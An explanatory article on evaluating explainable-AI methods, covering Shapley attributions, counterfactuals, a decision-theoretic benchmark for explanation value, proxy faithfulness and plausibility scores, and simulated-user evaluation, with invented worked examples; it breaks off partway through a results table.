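# Explanation quality in human–AI collaboration: what explanations convey and what users understand

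## What an explanation tells a user, and what the user takes from it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Typically, a model receives facts about a case and returns an output, such as a patient's disease risk or a loan applicant's credit score. A person reads the output and an accompanying explanation, then decides, for example, whether to order a biopsy, make a loan or appeal. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) formalizes this setting. The model turns a set of features into a prediction, and the explanation is a function of the features and the prediction. The person deciding may also know things the model never received, such as what a doctor notices with the patient in the room.

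An explanation can fail to help a user in two ways. It may contain nothing relevant to the user's question, or it may contain something useful that the user misreads. The first problem calls for a different explanation, and the second for clearer presentation or some training. Outcomes alone don't distinguish the two, because in both cases users receive an explanation and do no better.

### Kinds of explanation

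A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. SHAP, one of the most common methods, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. As Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, the features are treated as the players and the model's output as the winnings. The calculation starts with no feature known, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much each one shifts the expected output. It then averages each feature's shifts over every possible order. The averages add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over a comparison group, a property that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call completeness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. LIME, another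 common method, fits a simple model that approximates the original one for inputs close to the case.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, usually the smallest such change. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been 30,000 instead of 25,000.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots how a model's prediction for a single case changes as one feature varies across its range and the others stay fixed. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these curves because the older partial dependence plot shows only their average. In one of the paper's simulations, the predictions rose with a feature for some cases and fell for others. The average was almost flat, as if the feature did not matter, but the individual curves showed both slopes.

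Example-based explanations present other cases, which may be the most similar one with the same prediction, the most similar one with a different prediction, or a few typical ones. A written rationale gives reasons in prose, and its author may be a person or a language model explaining its own answer. Prose is easy to read, but no formula defines its meaning. Someone who reads that a short credit history "weighed against approval" still has to guess whether a longer one would have changed the result.

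### Informative about what

Informativeness is how much an explanation could reduce uncertainty about a stated target, for a reader who uses it perfectly. The target may be the model's behaviour or the fact on which the user must decide, and an evaluation has to name it, because the same explanation can be rich about one and empty about the other. (Guo and colleagues put a formal value on this, as the improvement in expected performance that an explanation makes possible on a specified decision task.)

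Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 papers that measured people's understanding and found that every measure concerned the true answer to the task, the model's output, or whether that output was wrong. Which of these matters depends on the person. A loan officer wants to know whether an applicant will repay, which is the true answer here. A rejected applicant wants to know how the model treats applications like theirs and whether it made a mistake. On yes-or-no questions, someone who sees the model's output and knows whether it is wrong also knows the true answer, since a wrong "yes" means the answer is "no".

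Some explanations inform users about both the model and the world, but users usually have to connect the two themselves. Suppose an explanation reveals that a model predicts disease from a watermark on the X-ray. Anyone can learn something about the model from that. A radiologist, who knows that watermarks have nothing to do with disease, also learns to give this prediction little weight, while someone without that knowledge learns nothing about the patient. Chen and colleagues use causal diagrams to argue more generally that, unless we assume something about what people already know about the task, explanations can improve their understanding of the model's outputs but not of the true answers or the model's errors.

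### Reading what is there and noticing what is missing

Users interpret an explanation correctly when they draw the conclusions it supports and recognise those it does not. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two abilities this requires, which are understanding "explicated" information and recognising "unspecified" information. Its example is the counterfactual explanation, which lists features whose values would have to change but does not show how important those features were to the model. A user can understand the list and still mistake it for a ranking of importance.

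An explanation's scope is the set of questions it can validly answer. An out-of-scope inference is a conclusion that a user draws without the explanation's support, and Xuan and colleagues observed real users drawing such conclusions. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of heart-attack risk to illustrate how users can read an attribution as if it were a counterfactual, or the reverse. A patient who sees that cholesterol has the largest attribution may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A patient who sees a counterfactual about blood pressure and exercise may conclude that those two matter most, when cholesterol does.

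A user can draw an out-of-scope inference, one the explanation gives no grounds for, and still be right. A test that scores answers only as right or wrong will therefore sometimes count a lucky guess as understanding.

### A constructed example: the number of loans

The following case is invented, and kept small enough to check by hand. A lender's model scores applicants on a single feature, the number of loans x that they already hold:

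score = 70 − 2(x − 4)²

| Loans held | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 38 | 52 | 62 | 68 | 70 | 68 | 62 | 52 |

An applicant has one loan and scores 52. Everyone in the comparison group has three or five loans and scores 68. The number of loans is the only feature, so its Shapley attribution is the difference between the two scores, 52 − 68 = −16. The applicant reads "number of loans: −16", concludes that fewer loans would help, and pays off the one she has. Her score drops to 38. A second loan would have raised it to 62.

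The attribution was faithful, since it came from the real model without approximation and correctly gives the distance between her score and the group's average. But she wanted to know which change would raise her score, and she can't determine that from the −16. Suppose a second lender's model gives 60 points for no loans, 52 for one, and 68 for three or five. The attribution is again −16, but this time paying off the loan would raise her score.

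This problem extends beyond toy formulas. Bilodeau and colleagues study attribution methods that are complete and also linear, meaning roughly that when features do not interact, each gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP satisfies both conditions. They prove that, among models about as flexible as neural networks, many pairs share an attribution but behave in arbitrarily different ways near the case in question. Someone reasoning about that behavior from the attribution alone is therefore not guaranteed to do better than random guessing. This is a worst-case result, and background knowledge can make an attribution more informative. If the applicant had known that the score changed linearly with the number of loans and that the comparison group averaged four loans, she could have divided 16 points by the three-loan difference and found that each additional loan added about five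 points.

An ICE curve would have shown her the scores in the table. A counterfactual could have been as short as "with two loans, your score would be 62". Either would have answered her question, but each could lead to new mistakes. She might infer from the counterfactual that every further loan helps, when seven loans would bring her score back to 52. If she saw the curve, she might conclude that borrowing more would make her more likely to repay, but the curve doesn't support that claim about the world.

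### Faithfulness, plausibility, trust and reliance

Faithfulness, which some authors call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. The loan case shows that users can misread even a faithful explanation. In their 2023 study, Xuan and colleagues explained only logistic regressions and decision trees, which are simple enough to inspect directly, so that nobody could blame a misreading on a distorted explanation. Users can also interpret an unfaithful explanation correctly and be deceived about the model. Xuan and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who manipulated explanations to hide a model's unfairness.

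The definition doesn't settle what counts as "driving" the output. Kumar and colleagues consider a feature that the model doesn't use but that correlates with one it does. One family of Shapley methods can give the unused feature credit because it carries information about the other, while another family always gives it zero. In an audit for discrimination, where a neutral-looking feature may stand in for a protected one, the two families could lead to different findings about the same model.

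Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, define it as the similarity between the AI's explanation and the one a human would give, and they want researchers to stop using it as a criterion. They cite a review in which 62 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation relied on it. Their main example is a model that is right 90% of the time. If more plausible explanations lead doctors to accept an extra 5% of its predictions, a tenth of those extra acceptances, or 0.5% of all cases, will be errors. The example shows that plausibility does not help doctors tell good predictions from bad when it is unrelated to whether the prediction is right. It does not show that doctors end up worse off, because the other 4.5% are correct predictions they would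 not otherwise have accepted.

Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's recommendations. Reliance is appropriate when the user follows good advice and rejects bad advice. Chen and colleagues note that researchers often treat appropriate reliance as a sign that people understand where the model errs. But it is weak evidence of how people interpret explanations, since a loan officer with sound judgement may reject a bad recommendation without looking at the explanation. Trust is even weaker evidence of this. Xuan and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that people can trust unfaithful explanations regardless of how much they comprehend, and that a highly comprehensible explanation does not guarantee trust.

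### Four combinations

How informative an explanation is and whether the user interprets it correctly can vary independently. The table below uses the invented loan applicant again, and the target is the change in her number of loans that would raise her score. In this example, she knows nothing about the shape of the model beyond what the explanation contains.

| | Interpreted correctly | Interpreted incorrectly |
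|---|---|---|
| **Informative** | She sees an ICE curve, reads off that a second loan would lift her from 52 to 62, and infers nothing about her ability to repay. | She learns from a counterfactual that two loans would score 62, and concludes that seven would score higher still. |
| **Not informative** | She sees the attribution of −16, recognises that it leaves the direction open, and asks the lender for more. | She sees the attribution of −16 and pays off her loan. |

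The applicant who recognises that −16 doesn't answer her question has made no mistake, but a test of her decisions would show no benefit from the explanation. The test might also show no benefit for the applicant who reads too much into the counterfactual, even though her explanation contained the answer.

### Three levels of evaluation

An evaluation's ability to detect what users take from an explanation depends on who takes part and what they do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation that most later work still fits. In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers compute a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses, without human participants. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations,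 predicting the model's output without seeing it (forward simulation), or saying what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and the paper recommends including human-written explanations as a baseline.

A computed check would confirm that −16 is the correct attribution for the loan applicant, but it could not show how she understood it. In a simplified task, researchers could ask her whether a second loan would raise her score, and her answer would reveal the misreading. A study of real applications would record what she did next and how it turned out. If only some applicants received the explanation, the study could also estimate what Guo and colleagues call behavioural value, which is how much showing people the explanation changes their measured performance.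 Such studies cost more than computed scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed scores most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model or explanation.

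## Decision theory: how much an explanation could be worth

Suppose an experiment shows that doctors' decisions are two percentage points more accurate with an explanation than without it. Two points may be the most the explanation could have added, or it may have been able to add thirty, most of which the doctors missed. In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Guo and colleagues use statistical decision theory to distinguish these cases. They calculate how well an ideal reader would do on the same task with the same information, and compare real people with that reader.

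### The ideal reader's score

A decision problem consists of a state (the unknown fact that matters to the decision), a set of actions, and a utility function that scores each combination of action and state. The decision-maker sees a signal, which is all the information available about the case, such as its features, the model's prediction and the explanation. The analysis also requires the joint distribution of signals and states, which is how often each signal occurs with each state.

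In the paper's medical example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. The state is whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, while skipping the biopsy scores 0.5 either way.

The rational agent benchmark for a signal V is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

For each possible signal v, the agent uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state s is, computes the expected utility u of each action a, and takes the best one. Averaging over all signals gives the benchmark, and nobody who has only that signal can beat it on average. The baseline is the score of the same agent with no signal, who knows only the base rates and must choose one action for every case:

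R(∅) = max_a E( u(a, s) )

The expected utility of a biopsy equals the probability of disease, and the expected utility of not performing one is 0.5, so the ideal doctor performs a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is at least 0.5. If fewer than half of all patients have the disease, a doctor with no information about individual patients should never perform one, so the baseline expected utility is 0.5.

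Studies often omit the baseline, which can make ordinary results look impressive. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed an experiment in which people used charts of predicted arrival times to decide when to leave for a bus. The original paper reported that, with one of the best charts, half of all decisions earned more than 95% of the optimal payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who always left at the same time, without looking at a chart, could average between 90% and 96%, depending on the payoff scheme.

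The gap between baseline and benchmark also determines whether participants have any reason to look at the information they are given. In a hypothetical experiment on salting an icy car park, Wu and colleagues show that an ideal reader of the weather charts would earn about 94 cents per decision, while someone who ignored them would earn 92 cents. When the gap is this small, even a very good explanation can show only a small effect.

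### Why an ideal reader needs no explanation

Call the features X, the prediction Ŷ and the explanation Z. Proposition 1 of *Explanations are a Means to an End* is that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An ideal agent who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation. The agent can ignore the explanation, so having it can't make the agent do worse. Because the explanation is a function of the features and the prediction, an agent without it could compute it and act on it, so being given it can't improve the agent's performance either.

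Guo and colleagues derive this from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. One signal is a "garbling" of another if someone who has the second could produce the first from it, possibly by adding random noise, without knowing anything more about the state. Garbling a signal cannot raise expected utility in any decision problem, as *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) restates the result. Because a garbling can include random noise, the argument also covers methods such as LIME, which samples inputs at random and can therefore give two different explanations of the same case.

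The prediction is also a function of the features, so the ideal agent doesn't need it either, and R(X, Ŷ) = R(X). An ideal radiologist would need only the X-ray, but would have to know the true probability of disease for every possible image. If explanations of this kind improve real decisions, they must do so by helping people who fall short of this ideal.

Guo and colleagues describe two ways readers can fall short. Some extract too little information from the features, and a few importance scores may be easier for them to use than the full record. Others hold the right beliefs but choose carelessly. An explanation may help them decide whether to accept the prediction by letting them check whether it highlights features they would have considered important. Both kinds of reader need some prior knowledge of how the features relate to the state. Someone without it can't assess the prediction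 or the explanation, and would need to be told how likely the AI is to be correct.

The proposition also assumes that the model is fixed and that the ideal agent knows how its outputs relate to the state. The loan applicant from the previous section has a score of 52, which fits two lenders' models that give different answers about whether paying off her loan would help. If she doesn't know which model produced her score, a counterfactual about holding no loans gives her information she could not have computed from her features and score. The explanation then depends on the model as well as on her features and score, so the garbling argument no longer applies. An explanation can therefore give even an ideal reader information about how an unfamiliar model behaves, while adding no information about the disease beyond what the X-ray contains.

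### Three values and their parts

Guo and colleagues define three values. In the formulas below, H stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, B for their average utility with it, and B₀ for their average utility without it.

| Value | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(∅) | The most that information about the case could add to the base rates |
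| Independent part | R(Z) − R(∅) | What the explanation is worth by itself |
| Contextual part | R(X) − R(Z) | What the features still hold for someone who has the explanation |
| Potential human-complementary value | R(X) − R(H) | The most that could be added to what people's own decisions already contain |
| Independent part | R(H, Z) − R(H) | What the explanation by itself adds to those decisions |
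| Contextual part | R(X) − R(H, Z) | What the features hold beyond the decisions and the explanation |
| Behavioural value | B − B₀ | What the explanation did for people's actual performance |

By Proposition 1, the formula for theoretic value does not include the explanation. All methods that compute explanations from the features and the prediction therefore have the same theoretic value on a given task, including one that highlights words at random. Hullman acknowledges in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that this is counterintuitive, and explains that the upper bound is a property of the task. A high theoretic value is a reason to run a study on that task, but not evidence that the explanation is good.

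The independent part, which does vary with the method, is how informative the explanation is about the state when the reader has nothing else. The contextual part is included because an explanation can also help people use the features, as when a heatmap draws a radiologist's attention to a shadow. The formulas can't predict how much of the contextual part people will gain from a particular method.

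R(H) is the score of a rational agent who sees only people's decisions and knows how those decisions relate to the truth, not the score of the people themselves. If people know things that the features leave out, adding their decisions to the features raises the benchmark, and Guo and colleagues then use R(X, H) instead of R(X) as the upper bound.

Researchers estimate behavioural value by assigning explanations at random. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation score below the baseline. Guo and colleagues treat that result as a sign of poor task design, since telling participants the base rates could have improved their decisions.

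For the biopsy example, they estimated the first two values from a public collection of chest X-rays. The disease was cardiac dysfunction, and blood tests determined which patients had it. The explanations were SHAP and LIME attributions and pairs of similar cases, one with the same prediction and one with the opposite. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. The potential human-complementary value was also about 0.12, and the explanations alone accounted for little of it.

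If the two values are nearly equal, R(H) must be close to R(∅), so the "human" decisions contained hardly anything useful beyond the base rates. Those decisions came from a rule-based classifier applied to the findings in written radiology reports, not from doctors. The second figure shows how much room there was to improve on that classifier, and there might be much less room to improve on a cardiologist. Because no doctors took part, the example also has no estimate of behavioural value.

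### Estimating the benchmark from complex data

Computing R(X) requires knowing how often disease occurs with each signal, which researchers can count when there are only a few possible signals. But no two X-rays are identical, so each image appears in the data only once, with its outcome. An agent that learned from those counts would get a perfect score on the data, but that score would not measure how well it could predict the next patient's outcome.

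Guo and colleagues therefore group similar signals into clusters and treat each cluster as one signal. Finer clusters keep more information, but each contains fewer cases, so its estimated frequencies are less reliable. Their algorithm splits the data in two, learns the frequencies on one half, and searches for the best-scoring clusters whose performance drops by less than 0.01 on the other half. It also ensures that the clustered features still determine the clustered explanation and the prediction, because otherwise Proposition 1 would not hold.

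Coarsening discards information, so the resulting benchmark tends to be too low, while the uncoarsened benchmark is too high. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the two as lower and upper bounds on the true benchmark.

A benchmark computed from clusters may not hold for people who see the original images, since they may notice a detail that the clustering removed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* therefore recommends that user studies show participants the same coarsened signals. For images, that might mean superimposing all the images in a cluster to make one composite. Radiologists do not read composites, so following this advice makes a study somewhat less realistic but keeps the upper bound valid.

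### A less informative explanation can do more good

The following numbers are invented. A question has two possible answers, yes and no, which are equally likely. Users see only an explanation, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. The baseline is 0.50 and the benchmark 0.80. Three quarters of the users read the explanation correctly and are right 80% of the time. The rest read it in reverse, perhaps because they take a negative sign for a positive one, and are right 20% of the time. Average accuracy is

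0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65

A second explanation points to the right answer only 70% of the time, but 95% of users read it correctly:

0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68

The less informative explanation leads to better decisions. In general, if an explanation is right with probability a and a share q of users read it correctly while the rest reverse it, then

accuracy = 0.5 + (a − 0.5)(2q − 1)

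The first bracket depends only on how informative the explanation is, and the second only on how people read it. Users could reach 65% accuracy with an explanation that indicates the right answer 80% of the time but that a quarter of them read backwards, or with one that indicates the right answer 65% of the time and that everyone reads correctly.

If training got everyone to read the explanations correctly, average accuracy would rise to 0.80 with the first but only to 0.70 with the second. The first would match the second if 80% of users read it correctly. A team that chose by current average accuracy would discard the first, even though it could reach a higher accuracy with training.

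### Finding where the information was lost

*Explanations are a Means to an End* gets R(H) by giving people's decisions to a rational agent as a signal. Researchers can do the same with decisions that people made after seeing an explanation, and so find out how much of its information reached them. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, justify the method by arguing that any information people use should eventually show up as variation in what they do. The agent learns how often each answer turns out to be right and then makes the best possible use of the answers. For the 80% explanation, the results are:

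| Users | Their own accuracy | Accuracy the agent recovers from their decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One who reads it correctly | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One who reads it in reverse | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| One who guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everyone pooled, 75% correct and 25% reversed | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The user who always reverses the explanation scores worse than the one who guesses, but her decisions contain all the information in the explanation, and the agent can use it by doing the opposite of what she does. The guesser's decisions contain none of that information, so adjusting them won't help.

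Pooling the users hides this. If the agent doesn't know who gave a "yes", that "yes" is right 65% of the time, and the agent can do no better than accept it. The missing 15 points of accuracy then look like information that no user absorbed, when in fact all the users absorbed the full signal and a quarter of them reversed it. Wu and colleagues note that, in general, this kind of recalibration cannot improve people's scores on a choice between two actions if they already score above the baseline.

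They recommend asking for probabilities, because many different beliefs can lead to the same yes or no. Probabilities wouldn't distinguish correct readers from reversers here, though they often help in other cases. A correct reader who sees an explanation pointing to "yes" and a reverser who sees one pointing to "no" would both report an 80% chance of "yes". The analysis has to treat each person separately and use several decisions from each. Over 20 cases, a correct reader would average 16 right answers, a guesser 10 and a reverser 4. With only one decision per person, an agent fitted to each individual could "recover" every answer, the same overfitting that made the uncoarsened X-rays useless.

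Wu and colleagues use these scores to break loss into parts. Δ is the benchmark minus the baseline. Belief loss is the benchmark minus the recovered score, and optimization loss is the recovered score minus people's own score, each divided by Δ. When a study compares several displays, their benchmarks may differ, and a display's information loss is the best benchmark minus its own, also divided by Δ. Here Δ is 0.30, so the 70% explanation has an information loss of one third.

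The names "belief loss" and "optimization loss" can mislead. The reverser has a false belief about what the explanation means, but her belief loss is zero because it covers only failure to respond differently to different signals. Her optimization loss is 0.60/0.30, or twice the value of the information. For the pooled users, the same formulas give a belief loss of one half and no optimization loss. A designer who saw only the pooled result would probably try to make the explanations easier to tell apart, even though the users needed to be told which way to read them.

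An experiment that Wu and colleagues re-examined illustrates the decomposition. Participants in a fantasy sports game looked at charts of a team's predicted scores with and without a new player. They decided whether to pay for the player and estimated the probability that the team would score more with the player than without. The estimates implied worse decisions than the ones people actually made, but recalibrating the estimates improved them considerably. Participants had evidently understood much of the information in the charts but had trouble expressing it as a probability.

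*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* divides the loss differently. It applies where people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and its baseline is the better of always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer. It compares the user with a rational agent who must follow the AI exactly as often as the user does but chooses the best cases for doing so. The reliance loss is the benchmark minus this agent's score, and the discrimination loss is this agent's score minus the user's. Both are again divided by Δ.

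Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 60 of them, and the available information would let an ideal user pick the right side every time. A real user follows the AI 60 times, as often as the ideal user would, but the AI is wrong on 24 of those. She ends up with 52 right answers, fewer than if she had always followed the AI. Her reliance loss is zero, and her entire shortfall is discrimination loss. A study that measured only how often she followed the AI would have found her reliance perfect. In one of the three earlier experiments reanalysed, discrimination loss was by far the larger of the two.

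Neither decomposition shows what an explanation should have drawn attention to. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* tries to identify this by measuring how much a rational agent who already knows people's decisions would gain from each feature of a case. The paper applies this method to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Of seven features marked by human labellers, a flickering face would have added the most to people's unaided judgements and the least to the AI's predictions. Showing people the AI's prediction narrowed this gap but did not close it. An explanation that pointed out the flicker might therefore help, though the paper does not test one.

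The method can miss features that matter only in combination. If the right answer is "yes" exactly when two coin flips differ, knowing one flip is useless without knowing the other. To allow for this, the paper averages each feature's contribution over all combinations, but the average includes only recorded features.

### Objections

People use explanations for more than making better predictions. A rejected loan applicant may want to improve her chances or contest the decision. Guo and colleagues reply that such purposes can also be treated as decision problems, and they formulate one for recourse, where the applicant wants a better score. Her action is a new set of features, and her utility falls as the squared gap grows between the score she wants and the score the model would then give her. This utility doesn't account for effort, so a change that takes a month counts the same as one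 that takes five years if both lead to the same score, but an evaluator could add a penalty for effort. Contesting a decision would also fit this framework. The state would be whether the lender made an error, and the action would be whether to appeal.

The reply is less convincing where people are entitled to reasons. The authors acknowledge that the law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons. Even if those reasons never changed what any applicant did, and so had zero behavioural value, the lender would still have to provide them.

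A second objection is that nobody knows the right utility function. In the biopsy example, an earlier version of the paper deducted 100 points for an unnecessary biopsy, none for a justified one and 10 for skipping the biopsy, so a doctor should have performed one only if the disease was more than 90% likely. The later version puts that threshold at 50%. An X-ray that raises the probability from 40% to 70% would change the decision under the second utility function but not under the first.

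The proposed analysis considers the worst case over proper scoring rules, which reward people for reporting the probability they really believe. Every decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule. When the state has two values, researchers need to consider only a simple family of rules, each corresponding to a choice between two actions with a single threshold probability at which the better action changes. If one signal's benchmark is at least as high as another's at every threshold, that signal is at least as informative for every decision problem. The proposed measure of a single signal's value is the minimum over all thresholds.

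Many pairs of explanations have no such ranking. Suppose half of all patients are ill. Explanation A raises an alarm for 60% of the ill and none of the healthy, while explanation B raises one for all of the ill and 40% of the healthy. Both are right 80% of the time. A doctor who performs a biopsy only when the probability of disease is above 90% can use only A, because an alarm from A makes disease certain and one from B means a 71% chance. If the threshold is 20%, only B is useful, because a patient without an alarm is certainly healthy under B but has a 29% chance of disease under A. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) spells out that when two utility functions rank two signals in opposite ways, neither signal is a garbling of the other. The choice between them still depends on the utility function.

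The minimum over all thresholds has a more basic problem, which is that it is always zero. The 80% explanation from the invented example leaves its reader with a probability of either 20% or 80%, so it has no value to anyone whose threshold lies outside that range, who will act the same way whatever it shows. Even a perfect signal is worth nothing at the ends of the scale, where one action is at least as good as the other in every state. An informative minimum requires restricting the thresholds to a plausible range, which is again a judgement about utilities. Hullman accepts that some subjectivity will remain, because researchers always have to choose which decision problem to study.

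The worst case is also calculated for ideal readers. Real participants respond to the scoring rule they think applies, and Hullman argues that researchers must tell them the actual rule and the base rates. If a study doesn't tell participants how they will be scored and then penalizes missed diseases heavily, someone who was trying to be right as often as possible will appear to have misread the explanation.

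Finally, all these quantities require a known state to score decisions against. Wu and colleagues exclude studies with no correct response, such as those asking how a chart made people feel. In medicine, a correct answer may exist but go unrecorded, as when a patient skips a biopsy. The X-ray example avoided this problem by using blood tests to define the disease. Changing the scoring rule would not have solved it, because any scoring rule requires a known outcome.

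## Scores computed without human users

Researchers who build explanation methods often rely on functionally grounded scores, which they compute from the model, the explanation, and sometimes an annotated dataset. Others train an algorithm to simulate the user.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test checks whether the features that an attribution ranks highest really matter to the model. The evaluator replaces the top-ranked feature with a neutral value, such as a grey patch in an image or the average income in a loan application, and runs the model again. Then the evaluator replaces the next feature as well, and continues until nothing of the original input is left. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. One way to summarise the fall is to average the outputs:

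D = [ f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ) ] / n

Here n is the number of features, xₖ is the input after removing the k top-ranked features, and f is the model's output. Lower scores are better.

In an invented example, a credit model gives an applicant a 0.90 probability of repaying. Replacing her income lowers this probability by 0.50, replacing her savings lowers it by 0.25, and replacing the age of her account lowers it by 0.05.

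| Ranking | One removed | Two removed | Three removed | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, account age | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Account age, savings, income | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

An insertion test instead starts from the neutral input and restores the features in order of rank. A faithful ranking makes the output rise quickly, so higher scores are better. The first ranking gives outputs of 0.60, 0.85 and 0.90, an average of 0.78, while the second averages 0.48.

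Both tests measure faithfulness, with some error. An image full of grey patches is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the model relied on the covered parts. Redundant features also cause errors. If either of two pay slips is enough for approval, removing one changes nothing, so that slip looks unimportant even though the model relied on it.

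Passing a deletion test would not have helped the loan applicant from the first section, because her attribution of −16 was already faithful.

### Localisation, stability and sparsity

Localisation scores compare what an explanation highlights with a region that people consider relevant, such as a radiologist's outline of a tumour. Intersection over union divides the area the two regions share by the area they cover together. If a heatmap highlights 100 pixels and the outline contains 80, with 60 in both, the score is 60/(100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. The pointing game counts how often the most strongly highlighted point falls inside the outline.

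These scores measure plausibility, because the outline records where a person would look. If the model relies on a watermark in the corner of the scan, a faithful heatmap highlights the watermark and scores zero. But if researchers plant the watermark and check that the model depends on it, they know what drives the output, so overlap with the planted region measures faithfulness.

To measure stability, evaluators change the input slightly, recompute the explanation, and compare how much the explanation changed with how much the input did. Sparsity is usually a count of the features that the explanation mentions. Both scores describe the form of an explanation. A method that highlights the same three words in every document is perfectly stable and very sparse, but it conveys nothing about how the model treated any one document. High stability can also be a bad sign. When an input is near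 a decision threshold, a small change to it may change the model's output sharply, and a faithful explanation then has to change sharply too.

None of these scores measures how people interpret an explanation, because the calculations don't involve any readers. Reversing the colour key on a heatmap would make readers mistake the least important region for the most important, but it wouldn't change any of the scores. A score might still correlate with how well people understand a model, but only experiments with people can establish that.

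### The dispute over plausibility

Jin and colleagues object to plausibility because, they argue, it leads people to accept more of an AI's advice without making them better at choosing which advice to accept. To support the claim that people accept more advice, they reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded 25 brain scans. The surgeons saw the AI's grade with a heatmap and rated, from 0 to 10, how closely the highlighted area matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it did not. After adjustment for how easy each scan was, a rating above 5 was associated with a rise in agreement from 77% to 94%.

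Jin and colleagues attribute this rise to plausibility. But surgeons who had already reached the AI's grade on their own may have found its heatmap more convincing for that reason. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the data which surgeons followed the AI and which followed their own judgement and happened to agree.

The second half of the claim rests on a theorem. Let h be the person's accuracy alone, m the AI's, and t the accuracy of the two together. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, and people accept advice according to its plausibility, then t can't exceed the larger of h and m. To do better, people must accept right predictions sufficiently more often than wrong ones. When the AI is the more accurate of the two, the condition is

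A > [ h(1 − m) / (m(1 − h)) ] · W + (m − h) / (m(1 − h))

where A is the share of right predictions that the person accepts and W the share of wrong ones. With a doctor who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time, a doctor who accepts half of the wrong predictions has to accept more than 78% of the right ones before the pair beats the AI alone.

This formula uses the same accuracy for the doctor's own judgment whether she accepts or rejects the advice, but her accuracy often differs between those cases. For example, a doctor might always be right on the easy half of her cases and right half the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 75%, while the AI is right on 80% of each half. If she finds its explanations convincing only when she has no firm view of her own, she follows it on the hard half and reaches 90%, even though the plausibility of its explanations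 is unrelated to whether it is right.

Jin and colleagues also compared 16 explanation methods on 370 test cases and found that methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations (rank correlation 0.84). This correlation follows partly from their definition of a misleading explanation, which is one whose plausibility exceeds the model's probability for the correct answer by more than 0.75. A method can therefore produce misleading explanations only if some of its explanations score above 0.75 for plausibility.

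The best defence of plausibility is that an implausible explanation can be a useful warning, as it was for the radiologist who learned that a model relied on a watermark. Jin and colleagues accept this use, provided that explanations are more plausible for right predictions than for wrong ones. They also accept that familiar features make an explanation easier to follow, but point out that a line of text can explain unfamiliar ones. The defence therefore supports reporting plausibility separately for right and wrong predictions, once a method has passed a test of faithfulness. It does not justify ranking methods by average plausibility, as a localisation benchmark does.

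### Algorithms that play the user

Simulated users come closer to measuring informativeness because they have to use the explanation to answer a question. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose a procedure for this in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. The researcher builds a dataset that pairs what a study participant would see with the correct answer to the participant's question, trains an algorithm (the agent) on part of it, and tests the agent on the rest. Repeating this for each explanation method shows which methods' explanations contain information the agent can use.

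One of their questions, which the loan applicant also needed to answer, was whether the model's output would rise if a given feature rose. For another, participants had to detect whether someone had corrupted the training data by replacing the ages of some high earners with the average age. For each question, they also recruited 20 online workers per explanation method. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

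| Question | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
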